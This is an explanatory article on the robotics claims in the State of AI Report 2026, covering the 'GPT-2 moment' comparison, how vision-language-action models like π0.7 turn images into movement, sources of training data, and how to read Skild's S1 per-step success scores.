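# Robotics and physical AI in the State of AI Report 2026

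## What does the State of AI Report 2026 claim about robotics?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of AI, summed up robotics as approaching its "GPT-2 moment". GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, which OpenAI built in 2019. It attempted many tasks it hadn't been trained to do and did most of them badly.

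The report is written by Nathan Benaich, founder of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests between $500,000 and $10 million at a time in AI companies in the United States and Europe. The first edition appeared in 2018. Ian Hogarth co-wrote the series until 2022, and Benaich has been its sole author since 2023, according to *State of AI Report*, Benaich's reference page for the series.

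The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026 as a free deck of 244 slides. It is accompanied by two shorter texts, a first-person launch essay and a set of web pages called "Explore" that regroup the slides under nine topics, including robotics. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary on a forum for users of the PyTorch programming library, gives a good account of the Explore pages. Each page has an introductory essay, a list of findings, downloadable data tables, answers to common questions and a dated list of sources. The summary's writer was most struck by how often Benaich explains what a number does not measure, for instance that a partial score on a task is not a completion rate. The writer also warns that much of the report is an investor's personal opinion.

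Benaich also publishes predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 59 he had graded from the 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 came true, 8 came partly true and 20 failed. The 2025 predictions did worse. Two came true, five came partly true and three failed. At least one of the older failures was about robots. The index of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* series lists a post-mortem on a wrong prediction about investment in humanoids.

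### The wording

In two sentences of the launch essay for *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) addresses robotics. He writes that "broader pre-training is helping robots generalize to unfamiliar tasks". For this reason, he thinks robotics "is approaching its GPT-2 moment", as new models, hardware and ways of collecting data come together.

A robot's policy is the program, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. For example, a policy might repeatedly take in camera images and output a small movement of the arm. Engineers used to teach robots one task at a time, and a policy for folding shirts was no help with loading a dishwasher. A robot foundation model is a policy that developers first train on data from many tasks, and often from many robots. This stage is called pre-training, and a shorter stage of training on a specific job usually follows.

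The main argument for pooling data in this way is that data is scarce. Abhinav Gupta, co-founder of the robot-software company Skild AI, says in The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026) that neither one task nor one type of robot yields enough data to train such a model, so Skild uses whatever it can get. Lee (2026), writing for LG's AI research arm, describes generalising across different robot bodies as the core objective of robot foundation models.

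Benaich argues that robots with a broader first stage of training do better on unfamiliar tasks, that language models went through the same change around the time of GPT-2, and that robotics is therefore nearing the equivalent point. He presents this as his opinion ("I think") and places the moment slightly in the future. The heading, "Robotics' GPT-2 moment and the rise of world models", omits the word "approaching", so a reader who skims will take away a stronger claim than he makes. The newsletter version of the essay, Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026), adds a line that ranks physical AI among the year's main developments, alongside AI agents and disputes over who controls access to AI.

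The claim also circulates as a "2.0 moment", a phrase that is not in the launch essay. The essay and the one-line version on the Explore page, which PyTorchKR reproduces in English, both use "approaching" and "GPT-2". In software, 2.0 is the second major release, which replaces a version people have already used, so a "2.0 moment" would mean that robots have a finished first generation. Rezvani (2026), in *Why physical AI 2.0 needs a reality check*, uses the number in this sense when he describes an industry that "physical AI 1.0" still dominates and that is moving to the next version. GPT-2 is one particular model with a well-known record, and a "GPT-2 moment" means that robots have broad abilities that nobody would yet rely on.

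### What GPT-2 did, and what it implies for robots

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text, using about eight million web pages. It didn't train the model separately to translate, summarise or answer questions. But some web pages contain examples of these tasks, and a model has to learn something about how the tasks work to predict those passages well. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue.

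GPT-2 did carry on, and the results were poor. In OpenAI's own tests, it answered about 4% of a standard set of factual questions correctly, and its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Researchers took notice because one model could do all of these tasks at all, and larger versions did them better than smaller ones.

GPT-3, released in mid-2020, was about 116 times larger. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* stresses that little else changed except the amount of training text. The researchers kept the same design and still trained the model to predict the next token. GPT-3 scored about 30% on the same set of factual questions when the prompt included worked examples. It was also much better than GPT-2 at in-context learning, which means doing a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's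 weights (the numbers that training adjusts). ChatGPT brought these models to the public in late 2022.

If robotics is nearing the same point, a broadly trained robot should manage some tasks that were absent from its training. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company Generalist in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then took the brush away and handed it a banana. The robot laid the banana flat on the table and swept with it. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had trained it to use either object for this task. The demonstration shows that transfer can happen, but not how often. Whether a task is "unseen" is also a matter of degree, as it was for GPT-2, whose training text contained some translations. Generalist itself says that a short demonstration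 reminds the model of something it can almost do already.

The comparison also implies that robots should improve steadily as their makers add data and computing power, without a new invention at each step. EgoScale, a paper from February 2026, offers some support for this, since its policy's performance rose predictably with the amount of pre-training data. In *Bessemer Predicts*, Levine, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), partners at the venture firm Bessemer, call the paper the first strong evidence that robot models follow the same scaling curves as language models.

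The supply of data is where I would expect the parallel to strain, if any part of it does.

Vedder points out that OpenAI could train on the web, where almost every new page contained something the model had not seen. Robotics has no comparable source of data. In an estimate Bessemer published in April 2026, Levine and colleagues put all the world's recorded robot manipulation at roughly 300,000 hours, compared with about a billion hours of internet video. The robot figure is uncertain, because Li reports that Generalist alone had passed 500,000 hours by that month. The two figures may measure different things, since Generalist learns from recordings of people handling objects. Even 500,000 hours, though, is only about 0.05% of the total for internet video.

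Finally, a GPT-2 moment implies that robots are unreliable for now. A robot that fails can break what it holds or stop a production line, whereas a bad paragraph from GPT-2 only wasted a few seconds of the reader's time. Levine and colleagues say production work requires 99.9% reliability, and they warn that progress from 80% to that level, which means cutting failures from 200 per thousand attempts to 1, is not linear. Lisa Yan, a founder who previously worked at the driverless-car company Waymo, told them that even the step from 99% to 99.9% takes longer than most people realise.

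The abilities also arise differently. GPT-2 and GPT-3 picked up new tasks from their prompts although OpenAI had trained them only to predict text. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, observes that the equivalent behaviour in robots does not seem to appear by itself. Developers often have to train the model specifically to take an earlier video as its instructions. Having to plan for the ability does not make it less useful, but it weakens the argument that scale alone will give robots unexpected abilities, as it did language models.

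### Other people's "moments"

Benaich is one of many people who compare robots to OpenAI's past products. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* also uses GPT-2 for the comparison but emphasizes that model's weakness, since robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. According to the headline, robots are already in that era, whereas Benaich says they are approaching it.

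Bessemer's partners used the label "GPT-2.5 moment" in April 2026. OpenAI never released a model of that name, but the partners' description is close to Benaich's: real capabilities, early signs of improvement with scale, and a wide gap between the laboratory and the field. Li goes slightly further, saying that physical AI is approaching its GPT-3 moment. Li cites Generalist's GEN-1.5 model, which can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. Ted Xiao, who formerly worked on robotics at Google DeepMind, said the jump in ability reminded him of first using GPT-3.

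Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, has made the boldest comparison, though his wording has varied. In January 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was "around the corner". A year later, Fortune (2026) noted that he told his audience at the CES trade show it was "nearly here", while the company's press release quoted him as saying it "is here". Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) carries a similar written statement, in which Huang names robotaxis among the first to benefit. NVIDIA's press release (2026), however, lists "the ChatGPT moment for robotics being here" among its forward-looking statements, the legal category for expectations that may not come true.

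Gupta told The Next Web in August 2026 that he saw the start of a "GPT moment" that would unfold over the next year to year and a half. He said it could not happen overnight because a company has to install robots one by one, first in factories and warehouses, then in public places, and last in homes. The article's headline describes the moment as "already here", which goes further than he did. The chief of the Chinese robot maker Unitree expects a ChatGPT moment within one to two years, according to TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’*.

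These labels make different kinds of comparison. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were research results, so comparing robots with them is a claim about what a model can do. ChatGPT was a product. Fortune points out that its underlying models had existed for years and that it succeeded because of the experience it gave users. Similarly, Paxton sees the essence of a GPT moment as a robot that people without a robotics doctorate can use for their own problems. For Levine and colleagues, the proof would be a robot that performs a complex task in an unfamiliar place with no person in the loop. Robots could well pass a GPT-2 moment and still be years away from meeting any of these standards.

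The comparison with GPT-2 does not establish how many years robotics will need to reach its equivalent of ChatGPT. Nearly four years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and the same interval from October 2026 would end in mid-2030. Benaich does not commit to that timeline, and none of the three predictions for 2027 in his essay is about robots, so his claim will be hard to grade later the way he grades his forecasts. Huang sells chips for robots, Gupta sells the software that runs them, and Bessemer holds shares in ten companies in the field, including Waymo. Benaich also has a financial interest, but his label is more cautious than any of theirs because it places robotics at an earlier stage.

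### The evidence and the author's investments

The essay supports the comparison with three systems, and the Explore page on robotics has a figure for driverless cars as its headline number:

- Skild's S1, a robot foundation model, performed unfamiliar tasks after watching video demonstrations, with no change to its weights.
- Wayve's GAIA-4 rebuilds recorded drives as simulations that respond to an AI driver, so that the view ahead changes when it steers or brakes.
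- Odyssey-3 learns to control robots, cars and games from visual pre-training and, for robot arms, tens of hours of demonstrations.
- Waymo's cars have driven 220 million miles without a human driver, a figure that Waymo itself now puts at over 270 million.

Of these items, S1 fits the claim best, because its experiment tests both transfer to new tasks and improvement with more pre-training. Odyssey-3 is also relevant to transfer, since its robot arms recovered from missed grasps although no demonstration had included such a recovery. GAIA-4 is a tool for training and testing a driver. It could speed up progress, but it is not itself an example of a robot that generalises. Waymo's miles almost count against the claim, because they show a machine doing one job reliably, whereas GPT-2 did many jobs unreliably. The figure belongs in a survey of physical AI but adds little to the comparison with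 GPT-2. The results for S1 and Odyssey-3 come from the companies that built them, as Benaich makes clear in the essay.

Benaich writes that he sees the trend through his investments in "companies like Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey". Sereact makes software for robots, Wayve develops self-driving systems, Black Forest Labs is best known for image generation, and Odyssey builds world models, which predict what will be seen next from what has been seen and the action taken. Two of the essay's three featured systems, GAIA-4 and Odyssey-3, come from companies he has backed. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), the firm's April newsletter, also announces Odyssey's co-founder Jeff Hawke as a speaker at its summer conference.

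The disclosure is more specific than the one a year earlier, when Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest without naming them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article on the 2025 edition. But he writes "companies like", so the list may be incomplete, and he presents the investments as a vantage point without warning that they might bias his choice of examples. On the reference page for the series, Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. That is a narrow sense of the word, since the report's owner profits if some of the companies in it do well. S1, the system his argument relies on most, comes from Skild, which is not among the four companies he names.

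## How does a robot foundation model turn images and instructions into movement?

Most leading robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots. If Benaich is right that broad pre-training helps robots with unfamiliar tasks, the help comes from these two stages.

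The start-up Physical Intelligence has published detailed papers on its VLAs, which makes them good examples. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an early model with 3.3 billion parameters, or weights. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from April 2026 with about 5 billion.

### What goes in

π0 takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the current angle of every joint. On a two-armed robot, one camera usually looks over the scene and the others sit on the wrists. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers. The words of the instruction become lists of the same length, and so do the joint angles. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can then process all of them together and relate the word "cup" to the patches that show a cup.

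Black and colleagues built π0 from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with 3 billion parameters. Robot recordings show a limited number of sinks, but the web has many captioned pictures of them, and π0 starts with what PaliGemma learned from such pictures. To find out how much this matters, they also trained a model without PaliGemma. π0 followed instructions much more accurately, but they acknowledge that size may explain part of the difference, since the other model was about seven times smaller.

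π0.7 has a short memory. It accepts up to four camera views and up to six frames from each, taken one second apart. It also accepts a longer prompt, which can name the next subtask ("pick up the peeler"), show pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and specify the speed and quality of the work.

Neither model receives touch data, so each has to infer from images and joint angles how firmly a gripper is holding a cup.

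### Two ways to produce a movement

The older method treats movement as text. Google's RT-2, from 2023, divides the range of each movement value into 256 intervals and assigns each one a token. The model predicts these tokens one after another, as a chatbot writes a sentence, and software converts them back into movement values. Developers can therefore train a robot model the same way they train a language model, and the training is stable.

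The drawback is the number of tokens. A two-armed robot might need 14 values for each command and 50 commands for one second of smooth motion, which makes 700 tokens. At 10 milliseconds per token, the model would need seven seconds to produce one second of movement. In 2025, researchers including several from Physical Intelligence published FAST, a method that shortens the sequence. It describes a stretch of movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as JPEG does with an image, and then compresses the result.

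The other method produces all 700 values together. The model starts with random numbers and adjusts them over a few passes until they form a plausible movement. Diffusion models, best known for generating pictures, work this way. π0 uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion.

The random start lets the model reproduce different ways of doing the same task. Suppose some people in the training data grasped a cup from the left and others from the right. A network that outputs a single best guess would tend towards the average of the two and drive the gripper into the middle of the cup. With a random start, the model can end up at either grasp.

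Black and colleagues compared π0 with OpenVLA, a larger model that predicts action tokens, after training both on the same data. π0 did far better on all five tasks, even when trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. This is weak evidence against action tokens themselves, because OpenVLA also produced only one command at a time, and Black and colleagues attribute its poor results to that.

π0.7 uses both methods. During training, its vision-language part learns to predict FAST tokens, while a smaller network, the action expert, learns flow matching. The action expert can read everything the larger part computes, but its errors do not change the larger part's weights. The developers thus get the stable training of the token method. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces movements.

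### The flow-matching objective

In training, the developers add noise to a recorded movement and teach the network which way to go to remove it. The network's weights are adjusted to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖ v(X, τ, o; θ) − (A − ε) ‖², where X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

- A is the recorded movement, a series of 50 commands.
- ε is random noise of the same size as A. Each of its values comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
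- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 there is only noise, and at 1 only the recorded movement.
- X is the resulting noisy movement.
- o is the observation, meaning the images, the instruction and the joint angles.
- θ stands for the network's weights.
- v is the network's output, an estimate of how X should change as τ rises.
- ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the correct answer.
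- E is the average over training examples, noise and values of τ.
- L is the loss, or the average error.

The correct answer is A − ε because X changes at that rate as τ increases. Black and colleagues write it as ε − A, but their procedure for generating movements works only with A − ε.

For example, if the person moved a joint to 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is −0.1, and the network should estimate 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. To generate a movement after training, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each of which adds a tenth of the network's estimate. If the joint value starts at −0.4 and the estimate is 1.2 every time, the value rises by 0.12 per step and ends at 0.8.

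In practice, the network isn't given the original recorded movement, and many recorded movements could have produced the same noisy one. It therefore learns the average of the directions that lead to them. In the early steps, that average may point between the left grasp and the right grasp. But as the values move towards the left grasp, fewer right grasps could have produced them, and the later steps complete a proper grasp from the left.

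Black and colleagues trained π0 more heavily at high noise levels, where the network must rely almost entirely on the observation. They did this because they expected predicting an action from the observation to be the hard part.

### Why the output comes in chunks

Both π0 and π0.7 output commands in sequences of 50, called action chunks. Many of the company's robots accept 50 commands a second, so a chunk lasts one second on those robots.

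Models predict actions in chunks mainly because computing them one at a time would be too slow. The robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, and π0 took 73 milliseconds to compute its output on a consumer graphics card. Encoding the images took 14 of these, the main network 32, and the ten flow-matching steps together 27. The steps are fast because only the small action expert runs again at each one. Chunks also keep a movement consistent. A model that started from fresh noise every 20 milliseconds could begin reaching for the left side of a cup and then switch to the right.

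A robot doesn't use new images while it carries out a chunk, so it may not notice that a cup has tipped over until it computes the next one. To shorten this delay, π0 uses only the first 25 commands of each chunk, which take about half a second. On slower arms, which accept 20 commands a second, it uses 16 commands, which take 0.8 seconds. In tests, averaging overlapping chunks made the robots perform worse.

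The robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk of actions. Ai and colleagues therefore simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so that π0.7 learned to produce chunks that continue smoothly from the movement under way.

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA handle timing by splitting each model into two parts. The first version of Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, used a large model in a data centre and a small decoder on the robot that turned the large model's output into about 50 commands a second. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released that September, can also write out its reasoning in words before the robot moves. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a 2025 open model for humanoids, the vision-language part runs about ten times a second and the flow-matching part produces 120 commands a second.

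### One instruction, start to finish

Suppose someone tells a robot running π0.7 to put a cup in the sink. The example is invented, but Ai and colleagues report the rates used here for a robot that receives 50 commands a second.

1. A high-level policy, which has the same design as π0.7, takes the instruction and the images and outputs a first subtask, "pick up the cup". A person can also supply the subtasks, and some developers use a general language model for this step.
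2. A world model with 14 billion parameters generates pictures of what the cameras should show once the gripper holds the cup. This takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips.
3. Software adds labels to the prompt. They ask for the highest quality score, no mistakes and a brisk pace, equal to that of the fastest 15% or so of recordings.
4. π0.7 combines the prompt with the latest images and joint angles and outputs 50 commands. This takes 127 milliseconds at most.
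5. The robot carries out the first 25 commands in half a second. For each joint, a simple controller compares the target position with the actual one and pushes harder the further apart they are.
6. The model computes the next chunk from new images, and the cycle repeats. Once the gripper has the cup, the subtask changes to "put the cup in the sink". The world model updates its pictures at each change of subtask, and otherwise every four seconds, while the arm keeps moving.

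In a 12-second job, the robot carries out 600 commands from 24 chunks. If the cup slips halfway through, the next images show it lying on the counter, and the next chunk starts from there. Whether the robot picks it up again depends largely on the training data. Black and colleagues argue that a model needs messy recordings because people who perform a task perfectly never demonstrate how to recover from a mistake.

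### Where the training data comes from

Developers draw on four main sources, and each has a different gap.

| Source | Cost | Volume | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation (a person controls the robot remotely) | High, because every hour ties up an operator and a robot | About 10,000 hours for π0 | Variety, since people must record each task on a physical robot |
| Video of people | Low for video that already exists | About a billion hours on the internet | Motor commands, forces and a robot's body |
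| Simulation | Low per run, once engineers have built the scene | Limited mainly by computing power | Accurate friction, cloth and liquids |
| Robots running on their own | Low per hour, once the robots work | Grows with the number of robots | Skills the robots do not yet have |

Teleoperation provides the most direct training data because it records the images and the correct commands together, but there is little of it. The ten thousand hours used to train π0 equal about five years of full-time work for one person, and that made it by far the largest robot-learning experiment its developers knew of in 2024. To master a specific job, π0 then needed another 5 hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest.

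Simulation produces training data much faster than human demonstration. NVIDIA said in March 2025 that it had generated 780,000 simulated runs in 11 hours, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, and that GR00T N1 performed 40% better when trained on these runs and real data together than on real data alone. Because the result comes from mixing the two, it doesn't show that a simulated hour is as valuable as a real one.

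π0.7 gets around the missing commands in human video partly through its world model. Video of people is enough to learn what a scene looks like after someone opens a drawer. The world model turns that knowledge into a picture of the goal, and π0.7, which has learned from robots, supplies the movement that leads there.

The model also learns from recordings of robots running on their own in tests of earlier models, including failed attempts. Training on these recordings without labels is harmful because the model learns a mix of good and bad technique. The developers therefore label each recording for speed, quality and mistakes, and ask the model for the best value of each when the robot is working.

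Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They sorted the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. As they added worse demonstrations, performance kept rising with labels but could fall without them. This matters for the comparison with GPT-2, which learned from web text of very mixed quality. A method that improves only on hand-picked demonstrations would soon run out of training data.

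### How π0.7 did on untrained tasks

π0.7 is a good performer on tasks it has trained on. Without any extra training for a particular job, it matched earlier models that Physical Intelligence had specialised in making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It even completed more laundry and boxes per hour. But the general model had learned from recordings of those specialists at work, and a version that had not seen any such test recordings did worse on all of these tasks. Someone still had to train the specialists first.

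Tasks without training recordings are a better test of Benaich's claim. In the most carefully controlled of these experiments, the researchers tested π0.7 on folding a T-shirt with two heavy industrial UR5e arms. The company had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms and never on the UR5e. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

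For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. Each had three attempts and no warm-up.

| | Full successes | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 80% | 85.6% |
| Operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The partial-credit score counts completed steps even when the whole task fails. The human operators made only about 30 attempts, so their true success rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and the result rules out a large gap but not a modest one. The operators would presumably also have improved with an afternoon of practice. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a skill can transfer from one robot to a very different one.

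π0.7 did less well on longer tasks. In the best-known example, researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the model made some false starts and did part of the job but did not finish, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The Decoder calls the unguided attempt a failure. The robot did much better when a person coached it with one short instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Skild's S1 gets its guidance from a video instead.

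The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the high-level policy to issue the instructions itself. On five tasks, the robot did about as well alone as it had with a coach, although nobody had recorded any new movements. This may be the more useful finding, because spoken instructions are far easier to collect than teleoperation data. But the robot did not work out the tasks by itself, since π0.7 supplied the movements for a plan that came from a person.

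π0.7 could do some short tasks without coaching, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones, although nobody had deliberately recorded demonstrations of these tasks. Across the experiments, Ai and colleagues reported success rates of 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. Success rates on familiar tasks often exceeded 90%.

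It is hard to tell how unfamiliar the tasks were. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot in a home pushing an air fryer's basket in or moving it, plus some related material in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. Neither shows a robot loading food. The researchers acknowledge that other related skills may be hidden in the data under different labels. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills, and that a user who gets the task done without new recordings has little reason to care whether the robot is doing that. This argument is fair for the air fryer but less reassuring for tasks whose parts are missing from the data. Without a searchable inventory of the recordings, nobody can predict which tasks those are.

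### The objection from LeCun and Hurst

On 8 October 2026, the day Benaich's report came out, MIT Technology Review published a much more pessimistic article about the field. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the magazine reported that leading systems such as Gemini Robotics can handle complicated jobs they have trained on, but that even they will very probably fail at tasks outside that training.

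Two researchers it cites doubt that more data will solve this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that the approaches that succeeded with language do not work for robotics. In January he said that the companies building humanoids do not know how to make them intelligent enough for useful work. Jonathan Hurst, whose company Agility Robotics makes robots that move bins, says it is fundamentally flawed to think that more training data is the answer.

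LeCun has a stake in the question because he is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (introduction to LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). An unsigned account of his January talk, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), describes the company as a bet against the current approach.

The design of VLAs gives the objection some support. Flow matching trains a network to reproduce recorded movements, and its formula does not measure whether the cup reached the sink. A small error can also move the arm to a position that no operator recorded, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. A chatbot's errors can compound too, but a robot's errors also have physical effects, such as knocking over the cup.

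π0.7 is evidence against the strong form of the objection. A model that could only repeat its training data would not fold shirts four times out of five on a robot that had never folded one. Nor would it follow instructions that contradict its habits. In the recordings, robots always put dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, which tended to struggle when an instruction went against the recordings.

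Ai and colleagues also removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks and retrained the model. It did markedly worse on unfamiliar short tasks than a model trained without a random 20%. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference came from variety. Recordings of a wider range of tasks helped with tasks that were in neither training set, though more recordings of the same few tasks may well be as useless as Hurst suspects.

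Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence (not the Levine of the Bessemer report), goes further in an article carried by BusinessGhana, saying that once a model starts to recombine skills, its capabilities rise "more than linearly with the amount of data". The paper doesn't establish this. Its two data experiments cover laundry folding and a handful of short tasks, and neither measures performance over a wide enough range to show whether it rises faster than linearly.

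Reliability is the largest gap. A success rate of 60–80% is an achievement on an unfamiliar task, but it is far below the 99.9% that Bessemer's partners want for production work. π0.7 could improve with further training on the task, though that would no longer test it on an unfamiliar one.

The company also chose the tasks, ran the trials and scored them. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Steve Newman (2026) warns against trusting demonstration videos, since a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Ai and colleagues avoid that problem by publishing success rates and scoring rules, but a company can still choose which unfamiliar tasks to report.

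LeCun's doubts about planning also remain largely unanswered. π0.7 had no workable plan for the air fryer task until a person provided one. But it already uses a world model to generate images of its next goal, and those images were critical to its success in a test that involved moving food from a microwave to a fridge. LeCun could reasonably cite that as support for learning to predict the world. It also suggests that the two approaches are less opposed than the debate implies.

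In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers through an online service. The company says the models substantially reduce the data needed for a new task or robot, but its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes customers still uploading their own recordings and fine-tuning a model before they use it.

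## What did Skild's S1 experiment show?

Skild built S1 so that customers wouldn't have to do the recording and fine-tuning that Physical Intelligence's models still need. A user gives S1 one video of a task, and the robot attempts the task without any change to the model's weights. This experiment is Benaich's main piece of evidence, and nearly all the public information about it comes from *Introducing S1*, a research page Skild AI published in August 2026.

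Skild argues that robotics is stuck in the "BERT era". BERT was a Google language model that engineers had to fine-tune separately for each use. Skild says that robots similarly need tens to hundreds of hours of recordings from the place where they will work before they can do even a moderately complex task robustly. With that much data, a policy with no pre-training can do as well as a fine-tuned foundation model. Skild concludes that the main, and perhaps only, purpose of pre-training is to let robots learn from one or a few examples.

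### How S1 learns from a video

During pre-training, S1 receives a demonstration of a task, with no written instruction, and learns to predict the right actions for it. The demonstration may involve a different room, camera angle or body, so copying the movements would not work. To predict well, S1 has to infer what the demonstrator is trying to do, which objects play the same role in both scenes, and how far the task has progressed.

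Skild AI says S1 learned to use the demonstration in its prompt because the training data was varied enough that the scene alone didn't reveal the task. If a counter with eggs on it always meant "crack an egg" in the recordings, the model could guess the task from the scene and ignore the demonstration. It would need the demonstration if the same counter appeared in dozens of tasks.

Skild published a timeline for one task, potting a plant. The soil, pot, plant and watering can arrived at the office at 8:54 pm. Staff set up the scene and started recording at 9:16. By 9:22 they had one first-person video of someone potting the plant, and at 9:27 the robot started work. Mossalgue points out in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that Skild's figure of 11 minutes leaves out the 22 minutes of setup. The figure also leaves out the time the robot spent on the task,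 and Skild does not say when the robot finished.

S1's training data comes from teleoperation, simulation, first-person video of people, and people using hand-held grippers or sensor gloves. Skild spends three times as much on checking data as on collecting it. For the main experiment, its researchers used filtered subsets of this data, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. The largest is ten times what Physical Intelligence used for π0, though π0's hours were all teleoperation.

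### The results

Skild trained two kinds of model on the same data with the same computing power. Their network designs differed only in the part that takes in the prompt. One kind received a video of the task, and the other received a written instruction, as a conventional VLA does. Both then attempted tasks from the training data and tasks that were not in it. The scores for familiar tasks at 100,000 hours come from *Skild AI S1* (Kira, 2026), and the other figures come from Skild's text.

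| Tasks | Pre-training | Video prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Familiar | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

On familiar tasks, written instructions work better when data is scarce, and video works slightly better when data is plentiful. On unfamiliar tasks, the score with written instructions rises slowly to 9% as data increases a hundredfold, while the score with video rises much faster. Skild calls these trends scaling laws, meaning regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of data or computing power used to train it. But Skild gives no equation, so outsiders cannot calculate the score a million hours of data would produce. The gains must also shrink eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

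Skild reports the 1,000-hour results of 53% and 43% for familiar tasks only. They are easy to misread in *Skild AI launches S1* (van Weelie, 2026), which quotes them straight after the scores for unfamiliar tasks and advises robotics teams that written prompts still work better below roughly 1,000 hours of data.

Skild shows S1 doing four unfamiliar tasks: potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit of parts. The tasks last up to ten minutes and take dozens of steps. Skild doesn't say whether the comparison included other unfamiliar tasks, and Kira says the tasks in the comparison last four to eight minutes. Kira also says the robots in the videos have two arms, but Skild doesn't name the robots. Skild hasn't published the number of attempts behind the 66% either.

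### Why 66% is not a completion rate

Skild reports "the average per-step success rate across all tasks". Each task consists of steps, such as digging a hole in the soil and lowering the plant into it. When the robot fails at a step, a person corrects the problem so that it can attempt the next step. The score therefore does not show how often S1 potted a plant from start to finish on its own.

Benaich accurately reports the number as a score on a "cumulative per-step success measure". "Cumulative" normally means that a step counts only if the robot has completed every step before it. If a task has five steps, the robot has an 87% chance of success at each, and an attempt ends at the first failure, the robot gets through the first step in 87% of attempts, the first two in 76% (0.87 × 0.87), the first three in 66%, the first four in 57% and all five in 50%. The average of these five figures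 is 67%, almost the same as S1's score, but the robot completes the whole task in only half of its attempts.

Skild's written definition doesn't include the word "cumulative", though, and the rescues imply that a step can count even after an earlier failure. NVIDIA, whose chips and simulation software Skild uses, describes S1 as succeeding about 66% of the time at each step. On this reading, a robot that was equally good at all five steps would finish without help in 13% of attempts (0.66 to the fifth power).

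The difference is much larger on longer tasks. Over 24 steps, a cumulative score of 66% would mean a completion rate of about 43%, while a plain average of 66% would mean about one success in 21,000 attempts.

Both calculations assume that every step is equally hard and that one step's result does not affect the next, which isn't true of real tasks. If the robot always fails one step, its completion rate is zero however well it does the rest. The rate could approach 66% if the robot does some attempts perfectly and others badly throughout. Skild could show the actual rate by publishing the share of attempts that needed no rescue.

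*JEPA-ICL* (2026) reports both kinds of score for a policy that also follows human videos. In familiar tasks, the policy completed 91.1% of the steps and 80.0% of the whole tasks. A rival system, Zero-WAM, completed 91.3% of the steps but only 68% of the tasks. Systems with nearly the same partial-credit score can therefore differ by 12 percentage points in how often they finish a task.

Skild scored both of its models in the same way, so its comparison is still informative. S1 had a sevenfold advantage on steps over the model with written instructions, but its advantage on finished tasks, which are what a factory pays for, may not be sevenfold.

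### What the baseline isolates

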